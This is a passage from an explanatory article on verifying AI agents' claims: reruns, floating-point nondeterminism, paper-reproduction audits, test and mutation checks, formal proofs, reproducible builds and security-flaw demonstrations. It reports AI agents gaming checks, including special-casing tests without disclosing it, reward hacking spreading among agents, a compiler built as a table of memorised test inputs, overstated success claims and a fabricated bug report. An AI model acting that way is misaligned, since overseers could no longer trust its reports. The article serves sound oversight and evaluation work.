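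The checker also accepts the contents of the agent's result files without verifying them. It ignores the agent's prose and code, but the agent or a program it wrote also produced those files, so an invented value saved under a clear label could pass. A tidy provenance record has the same weakness. Ding and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee that the recorded steps are the ones that took place.

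The finance agents could not have planted a number in this way, because Zhu and colleagues checked their numbers against a fixed copy of public filings. When an agent produces the files itself, rerunning its code is the most direct way to check whether the code produces the numbers in them.

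## Getting the same result from a second run

Suppose an employee reruns the agent's query a week later and gets 3.5% instead of 3.4%. The agent may have reported the wrong number, or a few payments that were pending last week may have failed since. The employee can't tell which without a copy of the table as it stood when the agent ran the query. A rerun only tests the agent's number if everything else that affects the result has stayed the same, or if somebody knows how much other changes could have affected it.

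### What has to stay the same

Besides the version of the data, six things can change a result:

- *Code version.* Version-control software gives each saved state of a project its own identifier, but an agent may have run edits that it never saved there.
- *Dependencies*, the libraries that the code uses. A new release of a library may treat missing values differently.
- *Operating environment*, meaning the operating system and its settings. If the time zone changes, payments made around midnight on release day can move from "before" to "after".
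- *Random seeds.* A seed is the number from which a program generates its random-looking choices. If the agent estimated the failure rate from a random sample of payments, another seed would pick other payments.
- *Hardware*, because different processors can round the same sum differently.
- *Outside services*, such as an exchange-rate feed or a hosted language model, which their owners can change without notice.

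Four common tools each fix some of these.

| Tool | What it fixes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lockfile: a list of the exact version of every library, including those that other libraries need | Dependencies | Operating system, data, hardware |
| Container: a package that holds a program with its libraries and operating-system files | Dependencies and most of the operating environment | The host machine's system core and graphics driver; anything the program downloads as it runs |
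| Content-addressed storage: files stored under a fingerprint of their contents | The exact data and code files | How anyone made the files; whether a copy still exists |
| Workflow manager: a program that runs the steps of an analysis in a recorded order | Which step used which inputs | Steps done by hand; library versions, unless each step runs in a container |

People often share only the recipe for a container. If the recipe specifies the latest version of a library, building it a year later gives a different container, so sharing the built container is safer. Even using all four tools together does not keep the hardware or outside services the same.

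Developers of research agents often publish much less than this. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

### Why identical code can give different numbers

Two runs can differ even with the same code, data, libraries and seed, because computers round. Most programs store fractions in binary with about 16 significant decimal digits, and 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as 1/3 has no exact decimal form. Every addition rounds again, so the order of the additions matters:

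- (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3: the first sum gives 0.30000000000000004, and adding 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001.
- 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3): the sum in brackets gives 0.5, and adding 0.1 gives 0.6.

The error can be much larger when the numbers differ greatly in size. A common 32-bit format can store only multiples of 8 near 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

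Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, add up a long list of numbers by splitting it among many small units and then combining the partial sums. For four numbers, one program might compute ((a + b) + c) + d and another (a + b) + (c + d). If the GPU combines partial sums in whatever order they finish, the last digits can change from run to run. Programmers can force a fixed order, though this often slows the program, and another type of GPU or a new library version may still split the list differently. Setting the random seed does not prevent this variation, because it does not come from the program's random choices.

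The payment failure rate doesn't have this problem because counting whole payments involves no rounding until the final division. The problem can affect neural network training, where each step starts from the result of the previous one, so a difference in the last digit can grow until two trained models get noticeably different scores.

### How close is close enough

A rerun can agree with the original at three levels:

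- *Bitwise agreement*: the two outputs are identical in every bit. Comparing their fingerprints is enough to check this.
- *Within-tolerance agreement*: the two numbers x and y satisfy |x − y| ≤ t, for a tolerance t chosen in advance.
- *Same-conclusion agreement*: the numbers may differ by more than t, but both support the claim.

The failure rate should match bit for bit, so any difference means the data, the query or something else has changed. A trained model's score needs a tolerance, which people often guess. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* is a guide for agents that rerun papers from ICML, a machine learning conference. It includes a sample log entry that reads "measured 0.841 F1 vs 0.843 reported (within noise)", where F1 is an accuracy score between 0 and 1. But two numbers aren't enough to estimate the noise. Someone has to run the same program several times with different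 seeds.

Suppose five runs score 0.836, 0.839, 0.841, 0.844 and 0.845. Their mean is 0.841 and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is s = 0.0037. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, one further run of the same program should land within

t = 2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 0.011

of that mean about 95% of the time. The multiplier would be close to 2 with many runs, but five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, which pushes it up to 2.78. The square root allows for error in the mean. A published score of 0.843 from a single run is therefore compatible with the rerun, as is anything from 0.830 to 0.852. A published score of 0.860 would need an explanation.

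Suppose the paper claims that its method beats an older one that scored 0.838. That score is also within the tolerance, so a rerun that matches the 0.843 doesn't show which method is better. Somebody would have to run both several times to find out. A rerun can also fall far outside the tolerance and still support the paper's conclusion. On a smaller dataset, for example, the new method might score 0.79 and the old one 0.75. An agent that picks its tolerance or its level of agreement after seeing the difference can make almost any rerun look successful.

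### When one of the steps is a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the software always take the most probable token, which ought to give the same answer every time.

On a shared server, a second run often gives a different result. The server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the batch's size can affect how the GPU splits up its sums, which can change the last digits of the totals. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that change can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

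Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave an open-weight model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". They then rewrote the GPU routines to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. This made all 1,000 answers identical but slower to generate. Only whoever runs the server can apply this fix, so customers depend on their provider to adopt it.

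Judgements by hosted models can vary in ways that matter to the result. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports on a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI-written reviews of conference papers. The steadiest model gave the same score in all ten of its reviews for only 56.5% of the papers. (Despite the article's title, 56.5% is the share that did not drift.)

The usual remedy is to save the model's responses. Suppose the payment agent used a hosted model to sort 2,000 customer complaints by topic and reported that 31% concerned failed payments. If it saved each complaint, prompt and response, along with the model version and settings, anyone can recount the labels and should get exactly 31%. Every later step can be recomputed from the saved responses, but they don't show that the model would assign the same labels again or that the labels are right. An employee could check the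 labels by reading a sample of the complaints.

Once a company withdraws a hosted model, saved responses may be all that remains. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes an audit of ICML papers that found four relying on models that are no longer available, so nobody can rerun those experiments as published. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem as long as someone keeps a copy.

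If the original model is unavailable, a rerun can use a similar one, but this changes what the rerun tests. For a public challenge to reproduce ICML papers, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, let participants replace a proprietary model with a comparable open one. The result still counted as a full reproduction if the model was not the paper's contribution and the participant documented the swap. Such a rerun is closer to replication than to recomputation, because the new model may be the reason for any difference in the numbers.

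### How often agents can rerun published papers

The audit that found the four withdrawn models came from SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago. In July 2026 SAI published its review of all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026, the top 0.7% of submissions. Its system downloaded each paper's code, models and data, set up the environment, ran the experiments and compared the results with the paper's claims.

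According to 机器之心, SAI completed reruns of 105 papers. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of them and more than 80% in only 8, and the median paper had 28–30% of its claims reproduced. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) gives the same counts of 34 and 8, but out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. With either total, about a third of the papers pass the 40% mark and fewer than a tenth pass 80%. 程 also calls the other 58 papers impossible to reproduce, which is too strong because the audit may have reproduced up to 40% of the claims in each.

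Some of the shortfall came from experiments that SAI had not run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for, rather than from the papers. When SAI left those experiments out, the median rose to 42–50%. Cost is a serious obstacle. SAI put the median price of a full rerun at about $8,900 and the highest at nearly $2.2 million.

The public challenge, which Hugging Face ran with the research site AlphaXiv, covered far more papers in less depth. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Participants fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12%. They chose their own papers and earned points for each claim they settled, which favoured papers that were easy to finish, so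 these figures don't estimate how much of ICML is reproducible.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a set of 310 tasks built from 100 machine learning and science papers. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure removed. It has an hour, internet access and a seventh of a powerful GPU to run experiments and redraw the figure. Many of the original experiments are too big to run within these limits, so the agent has to design a smaller version that still tests the paper's claim. Replica therefore mostly measures replication, in the sense of reaching the same conclusion as the paper.

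GPT-5.5 grades each attempt with access to the original figure, the agent's code and the full record of the session. It scores five things from 0 to 1: how much the new figure resembles the original, how well the new figure supports the claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing time, and whether the agent acted honestly.

Falck and colleagues trained their own agent, *Faraday*, on 242 of the tasks. Faraday is a fairly small model that plans the experiments and hands the programming to GPT-5.5. It outscored both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 60% of the 68 tasks kept back for testing, and its average score was 8% higher than GPT-5.5's and 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8's.

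These margins are small, and the judge's rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts, scoring 0.19 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The experts' agreement with each other was only 0.30. The researchers had picked tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed most, so agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks.

### Bad papers and bad reruns

When an agent fails to reproduce a result, the paper may be wrong or incomplete, or the agent may have rerun the work incorrectly. Some failures are clearly the paper's fault. SAI found one paper that claimed to train only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31% trained. Another reported a table of scores from a judging model, but its code included neither that model nor any script that could produce the table.

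Iversen, Nasri and colleagues looked for such problems in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* by having an agent compare papers with their code. Of 100 papers from another leading conference, 87 had released code, but the agent found the code behind every result it traced for only 8. It reported 609 discrepancies. Machine learning researchers reviewed 120 of them and judged 1.7% incorrect, so most of the discrepancies seem real, although the agent may have overlooked code that exists.

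Other failures come from the agent. In *ClaroAI-Bench*, O'Connell tested agents on 35 biomedical papers, and one agent with only a command line reproduced none of the results. This is weak evidence against the papers because the agent had so few tools. The benchmark gives separate scores for finding the data, getting access to it, obtaining the code, rebuilding the environment and matching the results, which helps show where an attempt failed.

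An agent can also produce a figure that matches the paper's without testing the paper's claim. One Replica task concerned Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and tested whether skills it had learned while exploring helped it with new crafting tasks. Claude's best attempt skipped the learning and supplied a ready-made library of skills for solving those tasks. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) guard against copying in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* by giving agents the data and a description of the methods, but never the paper, its code or its results. A program then compares the new tables with the originals cell by cell. If a cell differs, the cause may be a choice that the description left open.

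An agent that chooses what to check can also make success easier. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had agents turn each paper's claims into a list of targets, and counted a run as finished only when the saved files supported it, regardless of the agent's final message. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a summary of the work, reports that 12 runs on four papers matched all 158 targets. But agents divided the same papers into different targets from run to run, and some runs came closer to the published numbers than others.

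Repeated attempts by different people help separate the two kinds of failure, but they don't always settle the matter. In the ICML challenge, 242 papers received conflicting results from independent teams, and reviewers later disproved some of the claimed falsifications. An unnamed commenter on a post by ProCreations, who was second on the leaderboard, counted 405 claims that the judge had marked both verified and falsified. One was a mathematical statement that covered a setting of exactly 2/3. ProCreations tested that setting at 60 network widths, and the statement failed. Another participant tested four settings between 0.1 and 0.5 at three widths, where it held, and attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence. Both verdicts were reasonable given the evidence the judge had for each, but ProCreations had run the better test.

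## What tests and proofs show about a code change

Sentence (b) of the payment report is "My patch fixes the fault, and all tests pass." A *patch* is a set of edits to a program. *Maintainers* look after the program and decide which patches to *merge*, or add to it. Before merging this patch, they need to know six things, and rerunning the tests settles only the first two.

| Part of the claim | What the agent can attach | How to check it |
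|---|---|---|
| The tests run and pass | The test command and its log | Run the command on a clean machine |
| They pass on this exact version | A fingerprint of the tested code | Compare it with the code to be merged |
| They exercise the fault | A new test that reproduces the fault | Run it on the old code, where it must fail |
| The fault is gone | The new test and a statement of what should happen | Run it on the patched code, then try inputs the agent did not choose |
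| Nothing else broke | The project's full set of tests, unchanged | Run them all, and compare old and new behaviour |
| The maintainers want the change | The patch and an explanation | Read it |

### Running the tests again

Tests repeated on the agent's own machine may pass only because of a leftover file or an altered library. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) avoided this by shutting down the agent's container, copying out its files and running the tests in a fresh container.

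Passing tests are weak evidence for a patch if they would have passed without it. The agent should therefore supply a *regression test*, which reproduces the fault, and the company should run it on both versions. The test must fail on the old code and pass on the new. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition that applies the first of these conditions to tests written by agents. A test earns credit only if it fails on the unpatched code.

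The test also has to fail on the old code for the right reason. If it calls a function that the patch introduces, it will fail because that function doesn't exist yet, so somebody should read the error message.

### A wrong patch that passes its test

Suppose the fault concerns bank cards. A card is valid until the end of its expiry month, but the March release rejects cards during that last month. The release accepts a card if

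`year > this_year or (year == this_year and month > this_month)`

where `year` and `month` are the card's expiry date. The agent replaces this rule with

`year >= this_year and month >= this_month`

and adds a test: in April 2026, the service must accept a card that expires in April 2026. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, but the patch is wrong. In April 2026 it rejects a card that expires in January 2028, because 1 is less than 4. The old code accepted that card.

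*Mutation testing* measures how many errors a set of tests would detect. A program creates copies of the code, called *mutants*, each with one small deliberate error, and runs the tests on them. A mutant is "killed" if any test fails, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

| Change to the patch | April 2026 card | Mutant |
|---|---|---|
| First `>=` becomes `>` | Rejected | Killed |
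| Second `>=` becomes `>` | Rejected | Killed |
| First `>=` becomes `==` | Accepted | Survives |
| Second `>=` becomes `==` | Accepted | Survives |
| `and` becomes `or` | Accepted | Survives |

The score is 2 out of 5, or 40%. A low score like this is good evidence that the tests are weak, and the surviving mutants show what is missing. No test uses a card that expires in a later year, one that expires in a later month or one that the service should reject. If the company now tests a card that expires in January 2028, the patch fails and the error comes to light. But even a perfect score wouldn't prove that the code is right. If the company instead adds a card that expires in June 2027 and an expired card from March 2026, the patch passes, the tests kill all the remaining mutants and the score rises to 100%, even though the patch is still wrong.

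*Property-based testing* depends less on the tester happening to choose the right input. The tester states a rule for all inputs, such as "the service accepts every card that expires this month or later", and a program checks it on hundreds of random cards. In April, the patch wrongly rejects cards that expire in January, February or March of any later year. If expiry months are evenly spread, those are a quarter of the cards that expire in later years, so a hundred random cards would almost certainly include one.

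*Differential testing* runs the old and new code on the same inputs and lists every input where the results differ, without needing a rule. Over the 72 expiry months from January 2025 to December 2030, the two versions differ on 13. One is April 2026, which the patch was meant to change, and the other 12 are January to March of each year from 2027 to 2030. A person has to judge which differences are intended, but can read 13 lines in a minute.

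### How often passing patches are wrong

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, and from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people screened for quality. Each task has at least one test that fails before the original human fix and passes after it. Most also have tests that should pass both before and after the fix.

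In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) re-examined passing patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human developers changed along with their fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of these patches failed.

They then used differential testing, in which a language model wrote tests meant to pass on one fix, human or AI, and fail on the other. The tests exposed different behaviour in 29.6% of the patches. A difference is not necessarily an error, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. In one case, a geometry program wrongly reported imaginary coordinates, but only in a certain mode. The agent switched off the check in that mode, so the program also stopped detecting coordinates that really were imaginary.

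*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests with a form of mutation testing. GPT-5 wrote plausible but wrong variants of the human fixes, then wrote tests to reject the variants that passed the existing tests. The 30 top-ranked agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, about 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, a database program had to convert passwords to text before using them. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

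Before adding these mutants, Yu and colleagues had tried adding tests for relevant lines of code that no test ran. A test can run a faulty line without checking the result, and this step raised the number of tasks where the new tests caught a bad patch only from 190 to 198. Adding the mutants raised it to 251.

Tests can also be too strict. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests checked for details of the human fix that a correct patch might not share, and Yu and colleagues had to correct them by hand. The same problem affects SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI recommended in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, five engineers reviewed each suspect task. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests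 let incomplete work pass, while others required details that the instructions never mentioned.

The patches that Wang and Yu studied came from agents of 2025 or earlier, so error rates may be lower now. But the weak tests came from well-maintained projects, and a company's own tests may be no better. The company also has no human fix to compare the agent's patch with, so its old code and its description of the intended behavior matter more.

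### Code written to fit the tests

Besides making honest mistakes, an agent can make the tests pass without doing the work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) separates tampering with tests, such as changing an expected output, from writing code that works only for the inputs in the visible tests. The company can easily defeat tampering by running its own copy of the tests, but code written for the visible inputs will pass that copy too.

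Ghosh measured both with ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose visible tests contradict the task description or each other. No honest solution can pass these tests, so any model that passes has cheated. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180, and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120. All three models passed by special-casing, and none left an edited test behind.

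Including runs in which the agent had been warned of a review, there were 55 cheats. Fixed rules, such as a search for test values in the code, caught 27. A language model that read the work caught all 55 but also flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. When Ghosh asked for a final report on what the agent had changed and why, the agent disclosed the special case every time. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus never mentioned it in their 52 cheats.

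In Ghosh's study, adding one sentence that told Sonnet not to special-case tests cut its cheats on 60 tasks from 22 to 1. Such a rule may not be enough when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave more than 20,000 agents similar tasks with an explicit ban on special-casing, and reports that cheating still emerged and spread among them. Both studies used tasks that agents could pass only by cheating, so Ghosh's rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary work.

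Larger programs give an agent more room to satisfy the tests without building what they are supposed to test. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set 30 tasks that ranged from a small file reader to a whole operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of single features, while hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables or group rows, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The researchers measured

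gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's gap averaged 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how it searched for solutions. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points among those above 25,000 lines. One agent's supposed compiler was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

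Zhao and colleagues go too far in calling the whole gap "reward hacking". Combining features is harder than building them separately, so an agent that makes honest mistakes will also have a gap. Whatever the cause, the visible tests overstate how well the program works, and a company can detect this by withholding some tests from the agent.

### Patches that maintainers would merge

Maintainers may still reject a correct patch. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied this in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a patch that someone proposes for merging.) Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models and 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, without being told which were which.

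The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so their decisions are noisy. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still on average 24 percentage points below the automated test score, and METR concluded that about half of the patches that passed the tests would not be merged. Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

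The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tested newer models using tasks and grading criteria written by maintainers. A patch that misses an essential criterion scores zero, and the others also earn points for meeting lesser criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. A mergeable patch can still lose points for style, so these scores are not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. Many of the criteria cover things that aren't in the instructions. For example, if the same bug occurs in two places and the user mentions only one, a good patch fixes both.

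In the benchmark's first version, one task asked for a single function to print all warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new destination. A program can check how many files a patch touches, but finding a problem like this takes a person or a language model that understands how the project might change.

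### Proving that code meets a specification

Tests try some inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for verified code, describes it as a program, a specification and a proof that the program meets the specification. The three most common systems in this research divide the work differently:

- *Dafny* is a programming language in which the specification stands next to the code. It hands most of the proof to a solver, a program that looks for an input on which the code would violate the specification. If the solver can show that no such input exists, the code passes.
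- *Verus* does much the same for Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. In both systems, the author often has to add hints, such as a condition that stays true each time a loop repeats.
- *Lean*, the proof assistant, has the author build the proof in steps.

People have verified whole systems with step-by-step proofs, and *VeriSoftBench* (2026) cites the compiler CompCert and the operating system kernel seL4 as examples. It also calls the effort of writing proofs a bottleneck. Language models could reduce that effort, since a model can make a hundred failed attempts before it finds a proof that the checker accepts.

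Researchers now set models increasingly realistic proof tasks. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), models fill in missing hints in an existing program in the older DafnyBench, while in newer "vericoding" benchmarks they start from a specification and write both the code and the proof. VeriSoftBench and the thesis's own Dalek Bench use proofs from large existing Lean projects, where each proof depends on the project's own definitions. The first two kinds of task usually come with a specification, but a company with a faulty payment service probably has to write one.

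A common objection to verified code is that the specification may be wrong, or so weak that a useless program satisfies it. The card rule shows how easily this happens. In Dafny, someone might write:

```
method Accept(year: int, month: int, thisYear: int, thisMonth: int)
  returns (ok: bool)
  ensures ok ==> year > thisYear ||
                 (year == thisYear && month >= thisMonth)
{
  ok := year >= thisYear && month >= thisMonth;
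}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. It requires that if the service accepts a card, the card has not expired. The agent's wrong patch, shown below it, passes because it never accepts an expired card. A program that rejected every card would pass too. The specification should also require the service to accept every unexpired card. Changing `==>` ("implies") to `<==>` ("exactly when") would add that requirement, and Dafny would then reject the patch.

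A specification is often shorter than the code, so a person can review it more easily, although the specification of a whole payment service would be long. Mutation can also test a specification. If the verifier still accepts the program after someone replaces its body with "reject everything", the specification is too weak. *DafnyCert* (2026) aims to certify the strength of Dafny specifications. For a repair, the old program can supply most of the specification, for example "same answer as before, except for cards in their last month". Some useful guarantees, such as never reading outside a list, need almost no specification.

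These replies address weak specifications better than wrong ones. If the bank treats a card as expired at midnight in its own time zone but the specification uses the customer's, the service will get some payments wrong even though the proof is valid. The same agent should not write both the code and the specification without review, since one misunderstanding could affect both.

The company should also search the proof for gaps. Dafny lets an author assume a fact without proving it, and Lean accepts the placeholder `sorry` in place of a missing proof. Both have legitimate uses in unfinished work, but anyone who calls the code "verified" should list every such gap.

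### From source code to the running program

Reviewers read and test source code, but the payment service may run a *binary*, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source. The agent could have tested one version and installed another, as when GPT-5.6 Sol in *AgentSWE* vouched for a program file it had never run.

A build is *reproducible* if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same binary, bit for bit. The agent attaches the source version, the exact versions of the compiler and libraries, the build command and the binary's fingerprint. Anyone can then check the binary by repeating the build and comparing fingerprints.

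1. Fetch the source and confirm that it is the version the maintainers reviewed.
2. Set up the listed tools on a separate machine.
3. Run the build command.
4. Compare the new binary's fingerprint with that of the installed one.

If the fingerprints match, the installed program came from that source. Ordinary builds often fail this test for harmless reasons. A compiler may write the current time or a folder name into the binary, or combine files in whatever order the disk lists them. Unless developers keep the time, folder names and file order the same in every build, a mismatch leaves the claim undetermined.

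A signed build record links a binary to its source, but a company that relies on the record has to trust whoever signed it. With a reproducible build, several strangers can compile the source separately and compare the results, so an attacker would have to interfere with all of them. They still use the same compiler, though, and if it secretly adds a back door, every copy will have it.

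## What a working demonstration shows about a security flaw

Sentence (d) of the payment report is "An outsider can crash the parser that reads incoming payment messages." One bad message is enough to show that the parser can crash, even though a thousand passing tests couldn't show that it never does, so the agent's witness is a file containing such a message. The company also needs to know what counts as a violation, such as the parser stopping or reading memory it shouldn't, and which build of the parser to run. The agent can specify the build with a fingerprint.

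The agent has to hand over the file itself, because a description of the crash is easy to make up. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports on a talk by Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl. In May 2025 curl received a report of a flaw in its handling of the web protocol HTTP/3. Stenberg said he had wasted "far too much time" on the report, which looked credible and included setup instructions, a supposed proof of concept and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing as it runs. The debugger session was fake, and the function named in the report did not exist in curl.

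### Rerunning a crash

Many flaws in C and C++ programs are memory errors, where the program reads or writes outside the memory it has allocated, or uses memory it has already freed. These errors don't always crash the program, which may read a neighbouring value and keep running. Checkers therefore use a *sanitizer*, a detector that the compiler builds into the program to stop it and report any memory error it detects.

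To check the agent's file, an employee would:

1. build the parser from the stated source version, with the detector switched on;
2. start it in a fresh, isolated environment that contains nothing from the agent's session;
3. run it on an ordinary message, which should cause no error;
4. run it on the agent's file, and compare the detector's report with the claim;
5. repeat the run a few times, because some crashes depend on timing.

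*REVELIO* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates most of this. A cheap language model reads a project's source files and lists suspected memory errors. A stronger model then tries to write an input that triggers each of the most promising ones. It can test inputs as often as its budget allows, but it "cannot declare success by assertion". When it submits an input, a separate program runs it again in a new process and reads the detector's report. This catches a model that has misread a log or is reporting a crash from an earlier attempt.

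Revelio found 19 previously unknown flaws in seven open-source projects for about $300. Other software had been testing these projects with random inputs for five to eight years without finding them. Maintainers fixed 10 of the 19 within about two weeks. Accepting Revelio's results requires trusting the compiler, the detector and the *harness*, a small program that feeds the input to the code under test. Revelio uses the harnesses that each project supplies, on the assumption that an outsider could reach the code by the same route.

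### Flaws that cause no crash

Suppose the payment service lets any customer approve their own refund. A memory-error detector would find nothing wrong, because the program is running exactly as written. Somebody has to write a rule stating what should not happen, and if the agent writes both the rule and the demonstration, it can easily fool itself or the reader.

*MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tests suspected security flaws in the chips and low-level software that check a computer's other software as it starts. In one such flaw, the software accepted certain commands without checking whether the caller was allowed to give them. The agent demonstrates a suspected flaw by writing a test in the project's own test system. It could fake the result by deleting a security check and then showing that the check is missing. To prevent this, an ordinary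 program compares the agent's files with the originals and marks the demonstration "unverified" unless the agent ran at least one command and changed only test code.

This comparison can downgrade the agent's claim but never upgrade it. It doesn't take into account whether the test passed, since a test can pass because it triggered the flaw or because it confirmed that the code behaves properly. A second agent therefore reads the test and rejects it if it replaces the code in question with a stand-in or would pass whether or not the flaw existed.

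The last step in Mjolnir thus depends on a language model's judgement. Maintainers have confirmed 64 of its findings as new security flaws, so the system is useful. But in a trial on known flaws with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the reviewing agent wrongly dismissed 8 of the 18 flaws that Mjolnir had found, 7 of them before anyone had tried to demonstrate them.

In *Antiproof*, Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026) use a fixed program to decide whether to accept a proof. They distinguish a *proof of vulnerability*, which shows that code violates a security rule in isolation, from a *proof of exploitability*, which shows that an attacker gains some ability against a running system. For the second kind, they use an *oracle*, a small trusted program that the agent can't alter. If the claim is that an outsider can read protected files, the oracle puts a long random secret in such a file and accepts the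 proof only if the agent returns the secret, which is practically impossible to guess. People have to review the oracle and the test environment carefully, but can then reuse them for many flaws.

Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues (2026), in *ULYSSES*, use a similar oracle for web applications and run it on a different machine from the agent. They found that without an oracle, on a standard set of artificial flaws, only 42% of the successes their own agents claimed were real, compared with 19% for a simpler agent with the same tools. With the oracle, the figure is 100% by definition, because a success counts only if the oracle confirms it.

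The oracle detects the effect of an attack but not which flaw caused it. If an agent claims a flaw in the download page but gets the secret through the login page, the oracle still accepts the proof. So when Ulysses tests a known flaw, it also checks that the successful request matches that flaw.

None of these systems treats a failed demonstration as evidence of safety. Mjolnir leaves the finding open as unverified unless the attempt uncovers something that blocks the attack. Antiproof produced 180 proofs of vulnerability in the FreeBSD operating system but only 3 of exploitability. The other vulnerabilities may be harmless, or the agent may not have been good enough to exploit them.

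### Crashes that match the report

For sentence (d), any crash caused by an outsider's message is enough, but a report of a particular flaw needs a crash that comes from that flaw. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much this matters. Google's reviewing system Sashiko reads proposed changes to Linux and emails warnings to the developers. The paper presents ReproCue, which tries to turn such warnings into programs that trigger the fault.

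ReproCue produced a crash for 52 of 100 warnings, and in 49 of these the crash matched the warning. In the other three, it hit a similar fault elsewhere in the code. An older tool that steers random inputs towards a suspect piece of code crashed Linux in 27 cases, but only 9 of the crashes matched, so counting crashes alone would triple its number of confirmed warnings. For 61 of the warnings, the demonstration needed something other than the default environment, such as a different type of processor, so the agent has to deliver the environment along with the input.

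The researchers sent the 49 demonstrations to the Linux mailing lists. Maintainers replied to 35 and confirmed 34, or 69% of those sent. For Sashiko's text-only emails, the confirmation rate was 9.3%.

That comparison favors the demonstrations because the text-only emails include false warnings, which ReproCue had already filtered out of the emails with demonstrations. Even if none of the other 51 warnings was worth confirming, the rate for the original 100 would be 34%, still well above 9.3%. The two groups of emails also came from different samples, and a follow-up message may attract attention whatever it contains. A working demonstration probably makes maintainers more likely to act, but by less than the original comparison suggests.

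### Reachability, severity and novelty

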